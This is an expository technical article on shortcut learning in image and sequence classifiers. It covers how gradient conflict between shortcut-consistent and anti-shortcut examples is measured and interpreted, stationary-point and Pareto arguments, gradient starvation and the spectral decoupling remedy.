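# Gradient Conflict Between Shortcut and Intended Features in Neural Network Training

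## Shortcut features, intended features and opposing gradients

A neural network learns to classify from labelled examples, and often more than one rule gives the right labels. A network trained to recognise cows in photographs may rely on the shape of the animal or on the grass that cows usually stand on. Both rules work on photographs taken in pastures, but the grass rule fails when the cow is on a beach. Researchers call reliance on such a cue shortcut learning. One line of work tries to explain it by how training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Examples that fit the cue and examples that contradict it often push the weights in opposite directions, which is called gradient conflict. The question is whether gradient conflict predicts which rule a network ends up with, or even helps to determine it.

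### One dataset with two rules in it

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and researchers add colour to it to study shortcuts. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) paired each digit with a colour and gave between 95% and 99.5% of the training images their digit's colour, and the rest a wrong one. A network can identify most of these digits from shape alone or from colour alone.

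The designers want the network to use shape, so shape is the intended feature, the property that determines the label in the way they have in mind. Colour is the shortcut feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in training but fails to do so when conditions change. An image is a shortcut-consistent example if colour gives the right answer and an anti-shortcut example if it gives the wrong one. These two groups are also commonly called "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", or "majority" and "minority". The shortcut share, r, is the fraction of training images that are shortcut-consistent.

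Whether colour is the shortcut or the intended feature depends on the task. Nam and colleagues tested both cases, using training sets in which 99% of the images were consistent with the shortcut. When the task was to name the digit, the network scored 50.3% on test images with balanced colours, against 96.4% for a network trained on balanced colours. When the task was to name the colour, and the digit was the unreliable cue, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. Nam and colleagues concluded that an unreliable cue is harmful only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

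The anti-shortcut images are the only evidence in the training set against relying on colour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with no such evidence. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, and no training image contradicted that rule. With coloured digits, correction is possible because, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) notes, only recognising the digit classifies both the anti-shortcut images and the others correctly.

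However, a large network can memorise the few exceptions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The networks fitted every group of training images perfectly but classified only 60.0% of new images correctly in the group they handled worst. Fitting the anti-shortcut training examples is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule, and testing for that rule requires new anti-shortcut examples.

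### What a test set can and cannot distinguish

Researchers usually shuffle the data and set part of it aside for testing. Test images then come from the same distribution as training images (they are i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed) and contain the same shortcut in the same proportion. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule does well on both.

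For coloured digits with r = 0.99, simple counting gives the score of a rule that reads colour perfectly and ignores shape:

| Test images | Colour-only rule | Perfect digit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 99% | 100% |
| Ten colours assigned at random | about 10% | 100% |
| All anti-shortcut | 0% | 100% |

The two rules differ in accuracy by one percentage point on the ordinary test set, which is less than the error rate of a real digit classifier. The network that Nam and colleagues trained on balanced colours, with an accuracy of 96.4%, would score lower there than the colour-only rule. *REPAIR* (2019) points out that collecting more images by the same procedure would not help, because the problem comes from the procedure rather than the amount of data.

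Testing on randomly coloured images, as *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) did in an early ten-colour version of the task, shows whether a network relies on colour. A test set of only anti-shortcut images shows this more clearly because it separates reliance on the shortcut from having learned nothing. Chou and Hoang (2026) use such a set for a two-class task in *When Data Imbalance Helps* and stress that a score near zero shows that a network has learned the shortcut. A network that had learned nothing would guess and score about 50%.

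The behavior of real networks usually falls between the two rules. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, networks given ordinary training classified 75% of anti-shortcut test images correctly when r was 0.95, 58% at 0.98, 45% at 0.99 and 28% at 0.995.

A second coloured-digit task has the same name but poses a different problem. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) sorted the digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Even perfect digit recognition could then score only 75%, while colour matched the label on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on a test set with the colour link reversed. Because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, any method that simply minimises training error should favour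 it. In the ten-colour task, the digit always predicts the label and colour only usually does, so reliance on colour has to be explained by how training proceeds.

### Gradients, training steps and cosine similarity

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each weight one can ask how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The gradient is the list of all these rates, one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss climbs most steeply, so a training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

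new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Training on the full loss comes to rest at a stationary point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the whole training loss is zero.

The training loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is r·g_c + (1 − r)·g_a, where g_c is the gradient of the mean loss over the shortcut-consistent examples and g_a is the gradient of the mean loss over the anti-shortcut ones. We call g_c and g_a the group gradients.

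Cosine similarity measures how far two such lists point the same way. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Gradient conflict means that the cosine is negative, in which case a small enough step that follows only one group's gradient raises the other group's loss. The cosine doesn't measure the relative size of the gradients, so researchers also use the gradient norm ratio, the length of g_a divided by the length of g_c.

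### Same push on the digit, opposite push on the colour

A model with two weights can show where the conflict comes from. Suppose it classifies digits into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Weight a multiplies a reading of the digit, which always equals y. Weight b multiplies a reading of the colour, which equals ky on shortcut-consistent images and −ky on anti-shortcut images, where k is the strength of the colour signal relative to the shape signal. The margin is the model's output times the true label. It is positive when the answer is correct, and a correct answer has a larger margin when the model is more confident. The margin is a + kb for shortcut-consistent images and a − kb for anti-shortcut images.

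With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the step that lowers the loss is a positive multiple of (1, k) for the shortcut-consistent group and of (1, −k) for the anti-shortcut group. Both steps increase the digit weight a, but they change the colour weight b in opposite directions. The cosine between them is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). When colour and shape register equally strongly (k = 1), the cosine is zero because the agreement on a exactly offsets the opposition on b. It is −0.6 at k = 2 and +0.6 at k = ½. The gradients conflict only when k > 1, where the opposition on b outweighs the agreement on a.

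If training starts from a = b = 0 with k = 2, r = 0.99 and a learning rate of 1, the first step raises a by 0.5 and b by 0.98. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08 on shortcut-consistent images and rises from 0.69 to 1.67 on anti-shortcut images. Full-size networks show the same pattern early in training. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on shortcut-consistent digits fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on anti-shortcut digits rose at first and only later began to fall. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also reports that networks learn the colour rapidly at the start and that the digit becomes dominant only later.

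The two-weight model also comes to rely on the digit after enough steps, because its loss can approach zero only if both margins keep growing, which requires a to exceed k times the size of b. The cosine is −0.6 both after the first step, when colour decides the output, and at the end, when the digit does. The gradients in this model do conflict, but their cosine doesn't show which feature decides the output. Larger networks learn their own internal features, so their cosine can change during training and may carry information that it lacks in the two-weight model. They can also get stuck relying on colour, because once colour classifies most images correctly, those images supply hardly any gradient for learning the digit. This effect is called gradient starvation.

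### Two lines of research

Interest in shortcuts is older than deep learning. Geirhos and colleagues trace it through work on dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect", and through comparative psychology, including an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but had smelled the paint. The coloured digits date from 2018 and 2019. Researchers in this tradition mostly studied which features a network uses and how to change that, and they judged success by accuracy on anti-shortcut examples.

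The use of cosine similarity to measure gradient conflict came from multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several tasks at once and sometimes does worse than separate networks would. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) called two task gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. They wrote that conflict is not harmful on its own, but expected it to cause problems when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss is sharply curved.

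The two lines of work connect if "task" is replaced by "group of examples". *GRAIN* (2026) measures conflict between groups using the cosine similarity between their gradients and the length of the combined gradient. Chou and Hoang apply cosine similarity directly to the gradients of shortcut-consistent and anti-shortcut examples. Groups differ from tasks, though, because two tasks may have no solution that serves both well, whereas for coloured digits a solution that serves both groups exists by construction. The question there is why training does or does not reach it.

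### Accompanying, predicting and causing

Statements that gradient conflict "matters" for shortcut learning can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

Conflict may be correlated with an outcome. For example, runs that end on the shortcut may show more conflict than runs that end on the intended feature. Testing this requires many runs, a measurement of the cosine in each and an anti-shortcut test to sort them. The runs should also share their settings. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a study of quantities that might explain why networks do well on new data, a training setting can affect both the quantity and the result, with no causal link between them. The shortcut share, r, is an obvious candidate. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.995 lowered the accuracy of Nam and colleagues' networks on anti-shortcut digits by 47 percentage points,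 and it also changes the balance between the two groups' pushes. A correlation across runs with different values of r could therefore be due to r alone.

One remedy is to compare only runs with equal settings. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a statistical version, which calculates how much information a measure adds about the result when up to two of the settings are already known, and takes the worst case. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that measures with good average performance all failed completely under some change of settings. An average correlation for the cosine deserves the same suspicion, although those measures concerned generalisation as a whole rather than group gradients.

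A claim that conflict predicts the outcome needs more evidence. The conflict has to be measured before the result is visible, and the method that turns the measurement into a forecast has to work on runs that weren't used to choose it. A cosine that rises to zero after the network has already solved the anti-shortcut examples only describes what has happened. The forecast also has to be better than forecasts that take less computation. Anyone who can compute the two group gradients knows which examples belong to which group, so they can also measure accuracy and loss on the anti-shortcut examples at the same moment, with less computation. If early anti-shortcut accuracy forecasts the final rule just as well, the cosine adds nothing. The shortcut share and the size of the network are known before training starts, so using them takes even less computation.

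Early prediction of this kind seems possible. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) used a simple logistic regression on quantities recorded during training to forecast later out-of-distribution failure in a controlled shortcut task. Training time alone gave no clear signal. Summaries of how the quantities had changed over time worked much better than their current values, which is a reason to record the cosine throughout training rather than once. The predictor kept much of its predictive power when Monin applied it, without retraining, to a plainer architecture than the convolutional network it was trained on. But the signals that carried over were the network's confidence and the entropy (the spread) of its predictions, which don't require group gradients and so are another baseline to compare the cosine against.

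To show that conflict causes the outcome, an experiment has to change only the conflict. The method of Yu and colleagues removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, but this also changes the step length and the relative influence of the two groups. If the network then learns the intended feature, any of these changes could be responsible. A fair control would change step length and group influence by the same amounts but leave the opposition in place.

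The cosine might also predict well without conflict being a cause, because it reflects some other process that moves networks off the shortcut. Conflict might equally be necessary for networks to leave the shortcut but have no predictive value, if it were just as strong in every run. Chou and Hoang, whose experiments bear most directly on the question, claim only to establish correlations and leave causal interventions to future work.

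## How gradient conflict is measured and what the numbers can mean

Measuring gradient conflict takes a partly trained network, a set of shortcut-consistent examples and a set of anti-shortcut examples. Chou and Hoang describe a typical procedure. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, and in one version of the task the shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. At checkpoints during training they took these steps:

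1. Compute the gradient of the mean loss on each set, using the same loss function for both.
2. Write each gradient as one long list, with all the layers joined end to end.
3. Report the cosine similarity of the two lists and the gradient norm ratio.

They also recorded the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which the cosine rose above −0.1 and counted the conflict as resolved from then on, even if the cosine later fell again.

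*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much a small training step on one example changes the loss on another. If the two examples have gradients g₁ and g₂, the step −εg₁ changes the second example's loss by −ε(g₁·g₂), plus terms of order ε². The same formula holds for two groups of examples.

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), which compares ways of training language models on several tasks, therefore uses the dot product to measure practical interference and the cosine to measure only direction. Two tiny gradients with a cosine of −0.9, for example, barely interfere. *PiKE* (2025), on mixing datasets in language-model training, plots the cosine beside the dot product divided by the sum of the squared lengths. For exactly opposite gradients, this second quantity is −0.5 if they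 are equally long but about −0.11 if one is nine times as long as the other. Because it depends on both direction and relative length, the cosine and the ratio of lengths are easier to interpret separately.

### Which examples, which weights and which step

Gradients on training examples show what is pushing the weights at that moment, while gradients on held-out examples show whether a step would help with new data. Chou and Hoang used held-out sets of 2,048 examples each. Fort and colleagues compared pairs of training images, pairs of held-out images and mixed pairs, and found very similar results for all three, but they used standard image datasets without a planted shortcut. Training and held-out results should differ when a network memorises its few anti-shortcut training examples, as the waterbird networks of Sagawa and colleagues did. Those examples then have almost no loss, while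 new anti-shortcut examples still have high loss, so a gap between the training and held-out measurements is a sign of memorisation.

The choice of weights matters because the dot product for the whole network is the sum of the dot products for its layers, and layers with long gradients dominate it. Suppose both groups' gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of −0.9, and length 1 in another, with a cosine of +0.9. The cosine for the two layers together is −0.88, which hides the agreement in the second layer. *Towards Layer-Wise Personalized Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2024) measured conflict layer by layer between devices that train a shared model on their own data. Its introduction describes conflict as low in early layers and high in deep ones, but its measurements on a standard set of small photographs showed no steady rise with depth. These measurements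 give little support for measuring only the last layers.

Some studies can measure gradient conflict in only part of a network. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. It computes gradient cosines over the added weights on one fixed batch, and describes the result as a diagnostic rather than causal proof about the full model.

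A component shared by both groups' gradients can also hide a conflict. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* shows, under an assumption about how gradients decompose, that a common direction keeps the cosine between different tasks' gradients positive in supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). In the two-weight model from the previous section, the shared push towards the intended feature keeps the cosine positive when k is below 1.

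The raw gradient also differs from the step that training takes. Many networks train with an optimiser such as Adam, which averages gradients over recent steps and rescales the step for each weight separately. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) explains how either operation can turn a direction that lowers every loss into a step that raises one of them. With Adam's default setting, the running average is 90% its previous value and 10% the new gradient, so it may still point in the direction of earlier gradients. The paper calls a clash between current gradients a spatial conflict, and a clash between the current gradient and the optimiser's history a temporal conflict.

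An optimiser that rescales coordinates by different amounts can create a conflict within a single step. In an example from *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026), two losses have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the direction (1, −0.5) has a positive dot product with both. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10 turns this direction into (0.1, −5), whose dot product with the second gradient is −4.9. Plain stochastic gradient descent cannot create this conflict because it multiplies every coordinate by the same number. The paper reports conflicting updates in up to 86.3% of steps for networks that solve differential equations.

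Chou and Hoang trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but compared raw gradients. Their cosine measures whether the two groups' gradients conflict, but not whether the training steps helped one group at the other's expense. Measuring that would require multiplying each group gradient by the actual change in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues do work with actual changes, since they use "gradient" to mean the total change in a device's weights over a round of training.

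### Noise and timing

A gradient computed on a small batch is an estimate of the true gradient. When two such estimates are compared, independent noise leaves their average dot product unchanged but makes both estimates longer, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If the noise in each estimate is as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.9 comes out at about −0.45. Larger batches reduce the effect. For the same reason, a cosine between two group gradients isn't comparable with the average of cosines between single-example gradients that Fort and colleagues reported.

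In a network with a million weights, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) notes that strongly negative cosines are rare in such high-dimensional spaces. Chance could therefore explain a cosine of −0.003 but not one of −0.9.

A mean cosine near zero is hard to interpret. In *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), which adapts a video generator with an extra training loss, the extra loss conflicted with the main one in 41.25%, 57.5% and 52.5% of updates in the last 100 steps of three runs, while the mean cosine stayed between −0.004 and +0.002. The paper concludes that frequent conflict can cancel out in the average. This may be right, but two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time. Repeating the measurement on many batches with the weights frozen would help to separate the two explanations.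 Counting conflicts doesn't solve the problem, because a count ignores how strong each conflict is. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports the percentage of gradient pairs with a negative cosine in each epoch, so a cosine of −0.01 counts as much as one of −0.9.

The timing of measurements matters most at the start of training. Chou and Hoang logged accuracy every 100 epochs, or 400 training steps at their batch size. At r = 0.9, their one-layer networks already classified shortcut-consistent examples almost perfectly at the first log, so they had largely learned the shortcut by then. Chou and Hoang also saved checkpoints whenever anti-shortcut accuracy changed by ten percentage points. This schedule gives more measurements for runs that improve than for runs that keep relying on the shortcut, so a fair comparison between runs also needs gradients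 at fixed epochs.

### What a stationary point forces

At a stationary point of the training loss,

r·g_c + (1 − r)·g_a = 0.

If neither group gradient is zero, rearranging gives

g_a = −[r/(1 − r)]·g_c.

The two gradients point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. The norm ratio is r/(1 − r), which is 1 at r = 0.5, 2.33 at r = 0.7 and 9 at r = 0.9. For coloured digits with r = 0.99, it would be 99.

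The derivation does not depend on the network, the loss function or the shortcut, so it applies to any division of the training set into two groups, including a random one. Strong conflict late in training may therefore show only that the run has stalled while each group's gradient is still nonzero. A random split into groups of the same sizes would be a useful control. Its gradients must also be opposite at a stationary point, but they would usually be much smaller, so the shortcut can explain the size of the opposing gradients but not their opposite directions.

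This matters even when the gradient of the whole loss is not exactly zero. If that gradient is a fifth as long as the shortcut-consistent group's contribution to it, r·g_c, the cosine between the two group gradients must be −0.98 or lower. If it is half as long, the cosine must be about −0.87 or lower. Reporting the length of the whole gradient alongside the lengths of the two group gradients would show how much of the conflict comes from the groups' contributions cancelling.

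Measuring each layer separately is another way to check whether a run is at a stationary point. At such a point, every entry of the full gradient is zero, so in every layer where the group gradients are nonzero, their cosine is −1 and their norm ratio is r/(1 − r). If either value clearly differs between these layers on the training data, the run is not at a stationary point.

Chou and Hoang obtain the same ratio, r/(1 − r), by counting examples, and treat it as a minimum. But their two measurement sets are the same size, so the example counts in those sets cannot produce a ratio of 9. In the stationary-point derivation, r/(1 − r) is the ratio at which the two groups' contributions to the training gradient balance. During training, the ratio can be above or below this value.

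### Where the prediction loosens

Weight decay changes the condition. It shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and in its simplest form training comes to rest when

r·g_c + (1 − r)·g_a = −d·w,

where w is the list of weights and d the strength of the decay. The two groups no longer have to oppose each other. Both may push towards larger weights and more confident answers while the decay holds them back. In the two-weight model with k = ½, training with weight decay comes to rest at a cosine of +0.6. AdamW also rescales the gradients before the decay acts, which changes the balance again.

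The result is even weaker for gradients measured on held-out examples, because only the training gradients have to cancel. If the network responds to new examples much as it does to training examples, the held-out gradients will nearly cancel too. If it has memorised the anti-shortcut training examples, the held-out gradients need not cancel. The training gradients may then be close to zero in both groups, and their cosine depends on the small errors that remain.

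The norm ratio can also approach r/(1 − r) without a stall. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the weights never settle, because larger weights always lower the loss. The two groups' gradients on the colour weight b eventually cancel, while both groups continue to raise the digit weight a. With k = 2 and r = 0.99, the norm ratio approaches 99 even though the cosine stays at −0.6 and the digit determines the output. A ratio near the predicted value is therefore weak evidence of a stall unless the cosine is also close to −1.

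### Pareto stationarity

A related concept in multi-task learning is Pareto stationarity, which means that no change to the weights lowers all the losses at once, to first order. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) expresses this as the condition that some weighted average of the losses' gradients is zero. For two groups with non-zero gradients, this means that the cosine between the gradients is −1, whatever the ratio of their norms.

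A stationary point of the training loss is always Pareto stationary, with r and 1 − r as the averaging weights. The converse doesn't hold. At r = 0.9, gradients with a cosine of −1 and a norm ratio of 3 are Pareto stationary, but training would still change the parameters. The shortcut-consistent group's gradient is three times as large as the other group's after weighting, so its loss would fall and the other group's would rise. *MultiBalance* (2024), on recommendation systems, measures the distance from Pareto stationarity by the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which depends on both their cosine and their sizes.

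Training can reach a Pareto stationary point even when one network could fit both groups well. According to *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022), every Pareto optimal point, where no loss can fall without another rising, is Pareto stationary. The reverse is guaranteed if all the losses are strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), which neural network losses generally are not. If a network is large enough to learn the digit rule, it doesn't have to trade one group's loss against the other's, and training that stops where the two gradients cancel has got stuck.

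Conflict on a single example is even weaker evidence. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (Jung, Kang and Han, 2026) studies which images to label for networks that perform several tasks. If two task gradients on one image are exactly opposite, no small step improves both tasks on that image. The paper distinguishes this from stationarity over the whole data distribution, which is a stronger condition. A small step may still improve both tasks on average over many images.

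### Strong conflict while the intended feature grows

Training can make steady progress on the intended feature even when the cosine is close to −1. We calculated the numbers in the table, using r = 0.9, rather than measuring them. Each pair is the negative of a group's gradient, which is that group's push on the weights. The first coordinate is the shortcut direction and the second is the intended direction.

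| Shortcut-consistent push | Anti-shortcut push | Cosine | Norm ratio | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (−9, 0.9) | −0.98 | 9 | (0, 0.18) |
| (1, 0.1) | (−9, −0.9) | −1 | 9 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −0.1) | (−9, −0.9) | −0.98 | 9 | (0, −0.18) |

In the first row, the groups' gradients are strongly opposed along the shortcut and weakly aligned along the intended feature. After weighting by 0.9 and 0.1, the shortcut components cancel, so the whole step points along the intended feature. In the second row, the run has stalled. The cosines in the two rows differ by 0.02, which batch noise could easily hide.

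The third row has the same cosine and norm ratio as the first, but the network moves away from the intended feature. That would be odd in a clean task with two features, but it is consistent with both numbers. Real networks have no labelled axis for the intended feature, so an experimenter can't tell from the weights either whether the network is moving away from it.

The cosine and the norm ratio determine which group's loss a small step on the training loss will lower. If the cosine is −c, with c > 0, the anti-shortcut loss falls when the norm ratio is above c·r/(1 − r), and the shortcut-consistent loss falls when the ratio is below r/[(1 − r)·c]. At a cosine of −0.98 and r = 0.9, both losses fall only if the ratio is between about 8.8 and 9.2. The anti-shortcut loss would rise at a ratio of 8, and the shortcut-consistent loss would rise at a ratio of 10. These conditions apply to plain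 gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling could change the outcome.

### A cosine near zero

A cosine near zero may occur because the network has solved both groups, but it is not reliable evidence that the conflict has ended or that the network has found the intended rule. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that an example's gradient becomes negligible once the network has fitted it, so fewer examples then dominate the average. The cosine between two solved groups therefore depends on a few hard examples, and it is undefined if either group's gradient is exactly zero.

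Memorisation can also produce a cosine of zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski show this with a six-weight linear model trained on four examples. When the examples share no useful feature, each example's gradient affects a different weight. The cosines are then all zero, and fitting one example doesn't help the model fit the others or predict a new one. Similarly, Fort and colleagues observed that the average alignment between gradients in image classifiers fell towards zero after overfitting began, even for images of the same class.

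Noise can also bring the cosine close to zero, as can an exact cancellation like the one in the two-weight model at k = 1. Telling these cases apart requires other measurements. If both gradients are short and accuracy on new anti-shortcut examples is high, the network has solved both groups. If the anti-shortcut gradient is short on training examples but long on new ones, the network has memorised. If the cosine changes sign between batches while the weights stay fixed, noise is a likely explanation. Chou and Hoang warn that a cosine close to zero does not by itself show success, since the setting with the highest final average cosine produced the intended rule in only 3 of 60 runs.

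### A resistor network as a small test case

A simulated electrical circuit shows how unstable the cosine becomes when one gradient is small. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) trains circuits by adjusting the conductances of their connections. The inputs are the voltages at two nodes, and the output is the voltage at a third. The first task requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The second requires α and 1 − α for the same inputs, so it is identical to the first at α = 1 and reverses it at α = 0.

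Ibrahim computed the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at several points during training on the first task. The gradients were aligned when the tasks were identical and opposite when they were reversed. The cosine varied most at intermediate values of α, partly because one gradient can be very small near a compromise solution. Ibrahim therefore calls the cosine a local diagnostic of conflict, not a complete theory of forgetting.

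The physics of the circuit gives a more exact explanation (the derivation is ours). If the output is p for the input (1, 0), Kirchhoff's laws make it 1 − p for (0, 1), so both tasks depend on the weights only through p. The first task pushes p towards 1 and the second pushes it towards α. The cosine is therefore exactly +1 while p is below α and exactly −1 once p passes α. It flips at the crossing, where the second gradient is zero, although the circuit has hardly changed.

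The published losses fit this account. In one run, the loss on the first task after training was 0.081, which implies p ≈ 0.715. The loss on the reversed task should then be p², or 0.51, which matches the value the paper reports at the start of training on that task.

Ibrahim also tested how well the cosine predicts forgetting, meaning the rise in the first task's loss after training on the second. The test used ten circuits with twenty random second tasks each, plus the five fixed ones. The cosine before training on the second task had a correlation of −0.691 with forgetting, compared with −0.935 for the difference between the second task's two target outputs, which is known before any training. The derivation suggests that the cosine did worse because it can only be +1 or −1 in these circuits, so it gives the direction in which the second task will move p but not how far.

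## How fitting one feature removes the gradient for another

Gradient starvation begins when a network classifies an example correctly and confidently. That example's gradient then shrinks for every weight, including weights that could encode features the network hasn't learned yet.

### How the signal shrinks

With the logistic loss, an example with margin m pushes the weights by

σ(−m) × (gradient of the margin), where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

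The gradient of the margin m sets the direction of the update, and the factor σ(−m) scales it. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Suppose a network learns colour first, and colour alone brings an image's margin to 4. The digit's shape is as informative as before, but the image now contributes about 28 times less gradient for learning it than at the start.

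Fitting one feature can remove the gradient for another even when the gradients don't oppose each other. If colour is right on every image in the two-weight model, every image pushes the weights in the same direction, (1, k), and the cosine between any two groups' gradients is +1. With k = 2, the colour weight b is always twice the digit weight a, so the margin is 5a. When the margin reaches 4, a is only 0.8. On a grey image, the model would then be 69% confident, compared with 98% for a model that reached the same margin without colour.

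The digit weight *a* keeps growing, but extremely slowly. It takes about 58 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate) to reach 4 without colour and about 97 million with it.

When colour contradicts the label in some images, gradient starvation also changes how much each group of images contributes to the gradient. If colour gives a margin of 4 on shortcut-consistent images and −4 on anti-shortcut images, each anti-shortcut image contributes about 55 times as much as each shortcut-consistent image. At r = 0.95, the anti-shortcut images therefore contribute most of the gradient. At r = 0.99 they contribute less than half, although their share grows as the shortcut-consistent images approach shortcut saturation.

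The factor σ(−m) rescales an example's gradient without changing its direction, so it does not affect the cosine between the gradients of two single examples. The cosine between two groups' average gradients may shift somewhat, because the factor changes how much each example contributes to its group's average. The gradient norm ratio measures starvation more directly.

### From frequent features to strong features

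Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data where every example of a class contains one feature and only a fraction q also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights, they proved that the second feature remains poorly learned when training stops at a chosen confidence. If q is 0.1 and training stops at 99.99% confidence on examples with only the common feature, confidence on an example with only the rare one is at most 72%.

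Much of that gap comes from frequency alone. Even with a loss function that never levelled off, the rare feature would receive only q times as much gradient as the common one. Starvation widens the gap and leaves little gradient to raise confidence in the rare feature later.

Researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a network on them. The network scored 100% on test photographs altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. No training image contradicted the brightness rule, so there was no anti-shortcut group whose gradient could conflict with the rest. The accuracies show that the network relied on brightness, but they don't directly show that it did so because the gradient for other features had shrunk.

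*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, moved the emphasis from how often a feature occurs to how strong it is. In its opening example, two classes of points form two crescents in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and other common remedies didn't restore the curved boundary.

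For the formal analysis, Pezeshki and colleagues treated a very wide network as linear in its weights. They split its behaviour on the training set into orthogonal patterns, which they call features. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network has a response z* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens under logistic loss with weight decay when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the examples mix the features slightly.

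The two-weight model behaves similarly. With a weight decay of 0.01, the digit weight settles at about 3.4 if the images have no colour, and at 0.93 if colour predicts the correct label on every image and k = 2.

This condition compares the end points of training on different data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The condition also does not require any two gradients to oppose each other.

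### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. The loss for an example with output f becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)f²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A partly trained network can reduce the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. More confidence in the old feature also raises the outputs on examples that the network already classifies well, and the penalty makes this costly.

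The output penalty is called spectral decoupling because it makes the feature strengths cancel out of the equations, so each example's factor σ(−m) evolves independently. Under weight decay, these factors influence one another through the features the examples share.

If the network is flexible enough, every example ends with the same margin m, where λm = σ(−m). For λ = 0.1, m is about 1.6. In the two-weight model, the margins a + kb and a − kb are equal only if b = 0, so the penalty removes the colour weight. This happens only if the training set includes some anti-shortcut images. If colour is right on every image, the two weights still grow in the ratio 1 to k, and the penalty only stops their growth earlier.

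The paper reports large gains:

- On the two-class coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, test accuracy with the colour link reversed rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.
- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is rare among men, accuracy at recognising hair colour in the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.
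- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on images altered to mislead the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss on unaltered images.

The network trained on coloured digits had still learned colour. On images with the reversed colours but no digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as an ordinary network. But it was much less confident than the ordinary network, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

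These results are weaker evidence for the starvation theory than they appear. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the coloured-digit method on the test distribution, as other work on this task does, and caution against treating the result as more than a demonstration of control over features. The label noise in this task would also lead ordinary training to favour colour even without starvation. For CelebA, they used a variant with four settings, tuned separately for the two classes.

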